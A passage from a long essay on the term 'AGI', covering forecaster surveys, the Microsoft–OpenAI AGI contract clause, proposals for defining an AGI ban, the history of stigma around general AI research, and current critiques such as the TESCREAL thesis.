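The order of the questions is a more likely influence. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest case could well have led them to give a later date. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 mentions, ahead of the sciences with 77. Many AI researchers thus expected work like their own to be among the last automated,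 which looks like a poor guess now that AI agents write much of the code at AI companies.

The preprint adds two more explanations. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. Sarma and colleagues made this second mistake when they wrote that the estimate for full automation covers economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists in AI forecasting can read the question this way, researchers filling in a quick survey probably did too. A future survey could test this with separate questions about when machines will be able to do every job and when they will actually do them.

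Adamczewski merges both questions into one forecast, with a 20% chance of automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He worries that readers otherwise pick the number they prefer. Of seven papers he found that cited either result, six gave only the date for HLMI and one gave both. His concern is fair, but if respondents took one question to be about ability and the other to be about adoption, the merged figure is not a forecast of either. It is better to quote both dates and the wording of each question.

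Both dates may also be too late. In 2023 the respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. An OpenAI system proved part of one of the prize problems, the Yang–Mills problem, within about three years.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but in 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel in April and May 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed under the definition with the price limit. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

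The panel's experts also gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. Yet the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI has arrived. Comparing an average with a median is imprecise, but these answers fit Karnofsky's view that AI could transform the world before it counts as AGI.

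### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The ambiguity of "AGI" was a more serious problem for Microsoft and OpenAI than for forecasters, because the two companies made business rights worth billions of dollars depend on the term. After Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI stated that its non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. The board was to apply the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". OpenAI could therefore cut off Microsoft's access to new technology by interpreting a phrase that had no agreed test.

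In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as OpenAI systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to check, but OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect a profit until 2029, so even a major scientific breakthrough might have left it far from meeting the test. The test makes more sense as a way to protect Microsoft's investment, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn a very large return.

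In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's decision also mattered less, because Microsoft now had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. But OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end upon that confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first.

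A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest by preventing OpenAI from judging its own claim, but the announcement gave the panel no definition to apply. One panel of honest experts could have accepted Astra for its breadth, while another could have rejected it for falling short of ordinary employees. The decision might then have depended more on the choice of experts than on the model's abilities.

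The panel never had to rule on Astra. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have started a process that could end Microsoft's share of the revenue. But when Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, he could add that the term no longer had any effect under the contract.

Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who can revise the rule. In the Microsoft contract, these questions matter more than the meaning of "intelligence". OpenAI had reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft had reason to want it declared late, so leaving the term undefined gave power to whoever had the right to interpret it. This also made public statements less trustworthy, because a company that said it had reached AGI, or was still far from it, might have been negotiating. Companies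 can end a licence at a set date or sum of money without needing a theory of AGI.

### Banning AGI by its outcome

Some campaigners for an international ban on AGI describe AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, objects that a rule must apply before the harm occurs. If extinction is what makes a system illegal, nobody can prove a violation until extinction has happened, and by then no court would exist to enforce the ban.

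Other laws forbid dangerous conditions that officials can observe in advance. European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security even if nobody has deliberately broken in, and an American exporter who supplies restricted software without a licence commits an offence regardless of intent. International nuclear controls use quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Hernandez suggests that a ban on AGI could similarly name capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people.

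*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) asked whether a fuzzy definition would defeat a ban, since laws routinely use fuzzy definitions. Hernandez replies that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She adds that companies would exploit any vagueness, as multinationals do when they avoid tax without quite breaking the law. She expects an AGI ban to resemble the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which mostly threaten fines and don't stop a company from developing a forbidden system internally. In her view, a ban that companies could avoid 80% of the time would not be good enough.

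Readers of her post defended broader definitions. Several thought she was criticising campaign language that nobody intended to write into law. One pointed to a precise proposal to ban owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips. Hernandez accepted that her original claim had been too broad, but said that lawmakers who ask campaigners for details are often told only to ban anything that leads to extinction.

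Another reader argued that precise lists can miss their purpose. The American ban on assault weapons named models and features, yet powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles remained legal. This reader preferred a list of forbidden activities plus a catch-all rule against any new way of building superintelligence, which the United States and China would enforce with military force if necessary. LawAI, a research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule's failure to match its purpose, and discusses limits on computing power as one measure that can fail this way.

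A lawyer in Tokyo cited Japan's tax authority as an example of vague rules that work. The authority punishes companies that violate the spirit of a law even when they comply with its text, and its published guidance does not bind it if someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. Hernandez doubted this would work internationally, since companies could move dangerous projects to countries with weaker rules.

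Others would start with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrow it as scientists learn more. One version counts every AI system as AGI unless its makers can show that it cannot be dangerous. A critic replied that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, while nobody knows the equivalent quantity for AI.

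Hernandez is right about a rule that applies only after extinction, but her objection is weaker against a rule that requires regulators to judge beforehand whether a system *could* cause it. Regulators can already make such judgements about medicines and nuclear reactors because they have accepted ways of estimating the risks. No such methods exist yet for advanced AI. A workable ban would therefore probably state the outcome as its purpose, use named capabilities or amounts of computing power as its triggers, and let a regulator stop dangerous projects that those triggers missed.

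### Whether AGI is a milestone

People who write AGI into a ban or contract assume that reaching it would be an important event. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption in their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that, unlike the atomic bomb, AGI will have no observable moment of arrival and no sudden effect. Everyone at the first test in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked, and the United States used it in war three weeks later.

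Their main reason is that useful technologies spread slowly. Companies have to turn an invention into products, and then people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines that relied on a central steam engine. If AI follows the same pattern, a business or a government would learn almost nothing about what to do next from an announcement of AGI. Defining AGI by its economic effects would make the announcement meaningful, but then people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

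Events so far largely support them. Several people have declared since 2025 that AGI has arrived, but no sudden economic change followed. Studies up to early 2026 found that generative AI had little effect on overall employment, though economists disagreed about whether it explained the difficulties of young workers in the occupations most exposed to it.

AI that speeds up AI research is a more serious challenge to their argument. An AI company can use a better model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change how they work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

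On this basis, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The member of the group who expected the fastest progress had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

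Other researchers are less certain. In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. When asked directly, however, the median respondent saw only a 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

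Faster AI research would not remove every delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital would still have to test a new system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, even if a better model appeared every month. Their argument is therefore stronger for the economy as a whole than for effects that need few users, such as a cyberattack, or for progress within AI companies. Even in those cases, the automation of AI research is the event to watch for, rather than the arrival of AGI.

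People may disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how quickly its effects will spread. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could take over at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their work also predicted higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. This suggests that many people who dismiss forecasts of mass unemployment doubt that AI will be able to do the work, and would change their minds if it could. It does not show that either group is right about unemployment, and Anthropic's employees are not a neutral sample.

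## How research on general AI became disreputable

Vagueness is one reason to avoid the term "AGI", and the poor reputation that research on general AI once had is another. In the 1990s and 2000s, a computer scientist who talked of building a machine with human abilities could look like a crank, however carefully they defined the goal. The founders of AI had announced the same goal in the 1950s, and some of the world's richest companies adopted it in the 2010s. The sociological ideas of stigma and boundary-work help to explain why the goal became disreputable in between.

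### Stigma and boundary-work

Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), used "stigma" for an attribute that deeply discredits a person in the eyes of others. Whether an attribute is discrediting depends on what those people expect. Some Americans hid that they lacked the degree their job normally required, while others hid a degree so that nobody would take them for failures. People also tend to infer further faults from the first one, as when they shout at a blind person who can hear well.

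A stigma can pass to the bearer's family and friends. Goffman called this a "courtesy stigma" and quoted a letter from a 12-year-old girl whose classmates avoided her because her father had been in prison. The effect weakens with distance, but it gives people a reason to avoid or end relationships with stigmatised people. When one member of a stigmatised group makes the news, other members may gain or lose a little standing, even if they have never met that person.

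Goffman called people "discredited" if others already know about their stigma and "discreditable" if they can still hide it. A researcher can easily hide the hope of building human-level AI, for example by describing the work as pattern recognition. Goffman was writing about the stigma of disability, race and criminal records, which can do people far more harm than losing a research grant, so the comparison applies only to how stigma works.

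In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists protect their standing through boundary-work, which means describing science in a way that excludes someone else. This can win them authority and money, or keep rivals from getting a share. To exclude a rival from their own field, scientists may use labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur".

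One of Gieryn's cases is phrenology, whose followers claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on their skull. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, the phrenologist George Combe told audiences to test the theory by their own observations. The city's anatomists replied that only trained experts could judge it. They kept phrenology out of scientific institutions, and Combe failed to get a university chair or a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Scientists later took some phrenological ideas into psychology but never accepted Combe as a colleague.

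Gieryn doesn't accuse the anatomists of bad faith, and they also had evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men, but the philosopher William Hamilton measured it and found the opposite. Boundary-work can exclude an idea that deserves to be excluded, so finding it in the history of AI doesn't show that the people outside the boundary were right.

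### Failed predictions and AI winters

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected them to handle the full range of problems that the human mind can within a "visible future", as Nilsson (2010) recounts in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. Simon also predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Chess mattered to some of the optimists because they believed that the principles behind great chess also underlay all intelligent thought, according to Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of early forecasts.

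In 1973 engineers at SRI, a research institute in California, asked AI experts when certain products would exist. The median answers were:

| Product | Prototype | On sale |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic medical diagnostician | 1976 | 1980 |
| Voice-operated typewriter | 1985 | 1992 |
| High-quality automatic translator | 1987 | 1995 |
| Driverless car for city streets and highways | 1992 | 2000 |
| Robot servant for all household tasks | 2000 | 2010 |

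In 2010, Nilsson thought the dates for the first three had perhaps been only somewhat too early, but the driverless car and the robot servant still seemed a long way off. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) blames the field's habit of bold prediction partly on its vague core ideas and partly on opportunism.

The disappointments led to "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to withdraw support from most university AI research. The next boom relied on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. These could be useful within their field but failed outside it. John McCarthy is said to have told MYCIN, a medical expert system, about a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy, and the program did not detect the error.

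At a conference in 1984, the researcher Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high and that the field needed to discipline itself to prevent an "AI winter". Between 1987 and 1989, the US military's research agency, DARPA, cut its budget for basic AI and a related computing programme from $47 million to $31 million. AI companies closed, and membership of the main American association for AI gradually fell. Nilsson, who spent his career in AI, partly blames researchers who had made exaggerated promises.

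During the cuts, Carnegie Mellon University got more money for speech understanding and driverless vehicles. Both projects had a clear purpose, whereas it was hard to persuade sponsors to fund general-purpose machines. When Nilsson proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, sponsors would ask him, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" His answer, that it was supposed to be general-purpose, seldom satisfied them. The question was fair from someone with a specific problem to solve, but it put general research at a disadvantage even when nobody thought such research disreputable.

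### Avoiding the word "AI"

At AI's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they feared looking like "wild-eyed dreamers", the journalist John Markoff reported in The New York Times in 2005. Researchers could instead describe their work as machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems. Goffman's account fits this well. Someone who built speech recognisers in 1995 and called the work "AI" would have been linked to people who had promised robot servants, even without having made such promises.

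Researchers also had a more ordinary reason to change the name. Nilsson noted that work on specialised tools was merging with statistics, control engineering, image processing and linguistics. For a researcher who used statistics to sort images, "machine learning" was the more accurate description. A change of name is therefore weak evidence of embarrassment unless the people who made it say they were embarrassed, as Markoff reported they did.

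AI researchers also narrowed their ambitions. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described a major shift from programs with general problem-solving abilities to "performance programs", which were highly skilled in one area. He believed the field was about to turn back, and he hoped for general programs that would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), he was still arguing for general AI and proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

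Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes Nilsson as saying that concern for respectability had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers", in a passage that Ciro Santilli reproduces on his website. Nilsson had heard them argue that critics used to mock AI for its showiness, and that the field shouldn't risk its good name now that it had made solid progress. As a result, he said, researchers concentrated on aids to human thought and neglected attempts to mechanise human-level intelligence.

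According to Bostrom, several other founders of the field, including McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, felt the same way. They were famous, so they could complain more safely than a young researcher looking for a first job. The American association's magazine published both of Nilsson's papers, which means that a senior figure could argue for human-level AI in the mainstream.

The goal of human-level intelligence probably kept more of its appeal than published research and grant applications suggested. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thought that this goal had attracted most researchers to the field throughout its first sixty years.

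### Looking for hidden projects

Some general research continued under other names. In the 2000s DARPA funded "cognitive systems" that could reason, learn from experience, explain their actions and cope with surprises. It described the programme as an effort to build a "Personalized Assistant that Learns", and the largest project involved more than thirty universities and companies. At Stanford, Andrew Ng's group built a robot that combined vision, planning, speech and other abilities, and contrasted this approach with thirty years of work on separate parts of AI. Nilsson counted many such projects as likely steps towards human-level AI.

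These examples show that researchers could pursue broad abilities without calling the work AGI, but not that anyone chose a name to conceal a goal. An assistant for military staff also answered the question sponsors had asked Nilsson about his robots, so a practical label could have helped even if AGI had been respectable.

Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) found 45 AGI projects. A second survey, three years later, found 72 projects in 37 countries, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The new total included many projects that the first survey had missed, so the increase doesn't mean that 27 groups had started or disclosed AGI work in those three years.

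Both surveys relied on published information. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) warns that a project's real aims may differ from its stated ones. For example, most corporate projects didn't mention profit as a goal, although many presumably wanted it. A laboratory could also have kept its work on AGI secret, and a survey of public statements would have missed it. The counts are therefore lower bounds, and they don't show how much work researchers hid.

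### A community with its own name

While others avoided even "AI", the small group around Goertzel chose a name that made their larger ambition explicit. His Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute held a workshop near Washington in May 2006. The first full conference was held at the University of Memphis in 2008, and it became an annual event. The group also started a journal. Researchers with a design for a whole thinking machine could now present it to an audience that wouldn't dismiss it because of its goal.

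AGI researchers built their own institutions, whereas Combe had tried and failed to get phrenology a section within the British Association. Separate institutions gave the AGI researchers reviewers, readers and a way to find collaborators, but also made them easier to ignore, since colleagues who doubted the goal didn't need to attend their conference. The separation was never complete, and in 2011 the AGI conference met at Google's headquarters.

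The AGI researchers also did boundary-work. They called everyone else's research "narrow AI", which made successful specialists sound limited. Gieryn found that scientists often sharpen such contrasts when they want to expand into areas that others already occupy. Like the anatomists, the AGI researchers could sincerely believe in a distinction that flattered them, because most AI systems of the time were narrow.

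Some of their associates also made it harder for them to gain respect. Goertzel was director of research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named after the "singularity", a predicted moment when technological progress becomes unimaginably fast. Ray Kurzweil had popularised the idea and predicted it for 2045. Nilsson, who was far more sympathetic to human-level AI than most, called some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish" and noted that the idea had "provoked much derision". Speaking at an AGI conference might expose a programmer to the same derision, even one who only wanted to combine vision with planning.

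Sceptics didn't always distinguish the new movement from the old promises. In the year of the first workshop, Peter Kassan wrote in *A.I. Gone Awry*, in Skeptic magazine, that the quest for human-level AI was futile. Computer scientists and futurists had been saying for decades that success was near.

Researchers who worked on general AI remember a hostile reception. Goertzel had already dropped the book title "Real AI" because he feared controversy. Shane Legg told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences still rolled their eyes when he and his partners founded DeepMind in 2010. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has recalled in interviews that hardly anyone in industry was working on AI at the time. That describes neglect more than contempt, and companies can neglect an idea simply because it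 looks unprofitable.

This testimony comes from people who later succeeded, and a story of early ridicule makes their success more impressive. Combe also compared himself to Galileo. But Markoff's report and Nilsson's complaint, both made before AGI became fashionable, broadly support the testimony.

### How "AGI" gained standing

DeepMind stated that its aim was general intelligence, then produced results that other researchers took seriously. In 2013 it showed that one learning method could learn to play several Atari video games from only the screen pixels and the score. It trained a separate copy for each game, so this was evidence of a general method rather than a general system. Google bought the company in early 2014, reportedly for at least $400 million.

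In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Many AI researchers had considered Go a better measure of the field's progress than chess, because a player has up to 361 possible moves and no computer can search all the continuations. AlphaGo was a narrow system, but its victory raised the standing of a company that talked about AGI.

OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, before it had produced any research. Its charter later made AGI its official mission, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The Millennium Project, an organisation that studies the future, cites an estimate that $50 billion was spent on AGI between 2018 and 2023, but says such estimates vary widely. By 2018 the term had also reached one of the main AI conferences, where *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) listed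 the safety problems that researchers had identified and surveyed work on solving them.

By 2020, the large language model GPT-3 could handle a wide range of tasks, and from November 2022 ChatGPT let anyone test this breadth. The models made many mistakes, but people could now use AI systems that could reasonably be called "general".

OpenAI's launch is the clearest case of money, rather than evidence, improving AGI's reputation, because the company had no results yet. Its well-known investors made it more respectable, much as disreputable associates can damage a reputation, and well-paid jobs made AGI a safe career. Young researchers could now join a company that said it was trying to build AGI even if they didn't believe AGI was close.

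Evidence seems to have changed researchers' expectations more than money did. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022, even though companies were spending heavily on AI. In the first survey after ChatGPT's release, the date was 13 years earlier. Changes in the sample may explain part of that shift, and forecasts don't measure respect for the field. But if money alone had persuaded researchers, their forecasts should have started to move sooner.

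The two causes can't be separated completely, because money paid for the computers on which companies trained the models. Without investors willing to back an unfashionable goal, the evidence would probably have arrived later.

### Weak results or a bad name

Colleagues may well have rejected early AGI research because it didn't work. The early conferences produced architectures and theories, but no system that could do a wide range of tasks well. Even Nilsson wrote in 2010 that the approaches tried so far had led to useful tools and not to human-level AI. Brooks saw the lack of success as proof that the goal was very hard, and didn't suggest that researchers had lacked talent or effort. Reviewers didn't have to be prejudiced to turn down an ambitious design that had no results behind it.

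Some critics of AI explicitly judged it by its results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, called automatic theorem proving "a respectable branch of AI" because a finished proof is undeniably solid. He had almost nothing good to say about the rest of the field, which he thought lacked such results.

Others objected to the goal itself, regardless of its reputation. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, argued that programs already outperformed people in many areas, so matching people was in some ways too modest an aim. They added that there was no shortage of humans and that AI didn't need to imitate them any more than aeroplanes need to imitate birds.

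Weak results don't fully explain the bad reputation, however, because researchers whose own programs worked also avoided the term "AI", and Nilsson heard colleagues cite the field's solid progress as a reason for caution. Those colleagues were worried about what others would think. A bad reputation can also contribute to weak results by driving away students and sponsors, which leaves a topic with fewer people and less equipment. Comparing reviews of the same paper with and without "AGI" in its title would help show how much the name mattered, but the surviving accounts don't include such a comparison.

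Most likely, failure came first and stigma then prolonged it. Broken promises gave sponsors good reason to withdraw, and researchers who had promised nothing avoided the subject to protect themselves. The systems that eventually made AGI credible came mostly from a branch of mainstream machine learning, neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and not from the designs presented at the early AGI conferences. The sceptics were therefore largely right about those designs, but they had much weaker grounds for treating the goal as foolish.

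## Present-day objections to the word and to the people who use it

Researchers can now talk about AGI without ridicule, but the term's success has brought new critics. Some call it a sales pitch, some say it carries an ideology, and others think it makes a bad goal for research. Critics often combine these complaints. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, write that definitions of the term mostly suit either the finances of the organisations trying to build AGI or the mystique of "fringe ideologies". But each complaint needs its own evidence, because a company can use the term dishonestly without holding any ideology, and AGI can be a worthwhile goal even if the people who chose it were greedy or strange.

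### A word that raises money

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender describe AGI as a vague promise of abundance that helps executives raise billions and avoid accountability. They quote Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said in January 2025 that AGI was "coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. He was speaking at President Trump's announcement of Stargate, a huge investment in AI computing infrastructure. Hanna and Bender say such promises also helped motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

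The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". People selling earlier technical fixes had to explain how they would work, but someone promising AGI can skip the explanation because a machine cleverer than everyone will supposedly find the solution. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so building AI data centres is more likely to solve the problem, despite their emissions. AI Now replies that much of the problem is political, because solving it depends on cooperation between countries and on money to rebuild homes.

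According to AI Now, the promise of AGI also protects investment, because each product can count as a step towards something much greater. The idea of a race makes the outcome look inevitable and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the systems people already use. Technical experts gain authority over medicine or education, while nurses and parents have to fight for a say. As an example of what can go wrong, AI Now cites researchers who reported in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then criticised the researchers for missing systematic errors.

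Defenders of the word can point out that Goertzel and Legg chose it when an interest in the subject could damage a career, so it did not begin as a sales pitch. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Drug companies profit from medicines that work as well as from ones that don't, which is why regulators require trials. Outside testers such as Epoch can check claims about AI in a similar way.

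AI Now also criticizes people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, saying they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. Because this criticism is about the warnings' effects, it could apply even to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wants companies to stop building such systems. But a warning that helps sell a product may still be correct, and if it is, keeping quiet would be a poor way to reduce the danger.

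The complaint is most convincing when someone uses AGI to justify a present harm. A company that wants to offset a data centre's emissions against future discoveries could say which discoveries it expects, by when, and what it will do if they don't come, but it commits to none of this by saying "AGI will solve climate change".

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the acronym "TESCREAL" in 2023 for seven movements that they consider one overlapping bundle. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their thesis as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

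| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| **T**ranshumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the body, the mind and the lifespan |
| **E**xtropianism | People should settle space and create new kinds of "posthuman" minds |
| **S**ingularitarianism | Machines will surpass human intelligence, and people should help this to happen |
| **C**osmism | People will merge with technology and achieve most of what religions promise |
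| **R**ationalism | People can learn to reason better; a community formed around Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong |
| **E**ffective **A**ltruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| **L**ongtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority |

The historical claim starts with eugenics, the attempt to "improve" the human stock. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a paper by Gebru and Torres that distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children, and the second relies on newer technologies such as genetic engineering. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism belongs to the second wave, that it shaped the later movements, and that racist, ableist and sexist attitudes came with it.

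Critics also point to links with the AI companies. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has put tens of millions of dollars into longevity research and has written that people will be the first species to design their own descendants. Many of Anthropic's founders and some of its early backers had ties to effective altruism (EA), and Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

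Torres, who grew up evangelical and later spent years as a transhumanist, also regards the bundle as a secular religion. It offers immortality, a paradise without suffering and a kind of resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) likens the repeated "we believe" in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen to a creed. The TESCREAL label has spread beyond academic critics of technology. Sammons (2026) uses it in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, an article in a conservative Catholic magazine, and calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism".

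Altman's words are good evidence for one part of the thesis, that a leading figure in these movements influenced the founding of OpenAI. They don't show what OpenAI's engineers believe, and Gebru and Torres don't claim otherwise. Globaia notes in a public guide to their paper that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideas.

The link to eugenics is harder to assess. Whether Huxley's attitudes survived among later members has to be judged from their own writings and conduct, not from the origin of a word. Some of them openly discuss genetic enhancement. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, considers selecting embryos for intelligence. Supporters see a great difference between a choice by parents and a programme of forced sterilisation. Critics reply that both rank people by their supposed quality. This dispute has no bearing on whether a machine can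 do a job such as accounting.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that there is good reason to be upset about a movement that is powerful and often racist. That may excuse the tone, but it doesn't answer the historical objection. McCarthy proposed the Dartmouth workshop two years before Huxley popularised "transhumanism", and Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper about arms races. The thesis better explains why investors founded certain companies in the 2010s than why people have wanted to build thinking machines.

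### AGI as a conspiracy theory

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to conspiracy theories, saying both involve magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and hope for something transcendent. He argues that the belief diverts money and talent from more tangible problems and serves the interests of powerful companies.

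The comparison to a conspiracy theory fits a believer who moves the date of AGI every time it fails to arrive and never says what would count as failure. It fits the companies less well, because a conspiracy theory usually alleges a secret plot, and OpenAI published its aim in a charter. It also doesn't apply to a forecast with a definition and a deadline, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. In April 2028, anyone who accepts OpenAI's description of the system can see whether that forecast has failed.

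Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also call the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory, a left-wing one that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. This also goes too far, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom do belong to several of the seven movements, and one can say so without alleging a secret plan.

### Replies from the criticised communities

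In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan, a member of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, accepts part of the TESCREAL thesis. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would find the two parties very similar because both accept elections and free speech. Outsiders need a name for these shared assumptions, which insiders often don't notice.

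Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, has joked that he has "never in my life met a cosmist", but at least one prominent figure, Goertzel, has written in favour of cosmism.

Torres replies that the groups differ mainly about timing, and that both the cautious and the impatient ultimately want a civilisation that spans many galaxies. Brennan told Religion News Service that some differences are much larger. Andreessen expects AI to transform society roughly as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal. Brennan has been to parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct. Knowing that both sides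 hope to colonise space would be little help to a legislator deciding whether to pause AI development.

The two sides also disagree about the moral danger of longtermism. Torres argues that people who value trillions of possible future lives may sacrifice people alive today. Brennan answers that ordinary concern about climate change also includes people who don't exist yet. A longtermist who accepted the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change causes extinction, and saw no larger threats, should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists campaign about AI instead because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. The dispute is therefore mostly about the facts, according to Brennan. Torres's worry still has some force, because when so many possible future lives are counted, even a small chance of disaster can seem to justify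 extreme measures. Brennan says that most people in these communities reject such reasoning at some point but struggle to say on what principle.

### Six traps for researchers

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues, some of them at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, argue that AGI makes six existing problems worse. A north-star goal is a single aim that guides a whole field. Their objection does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

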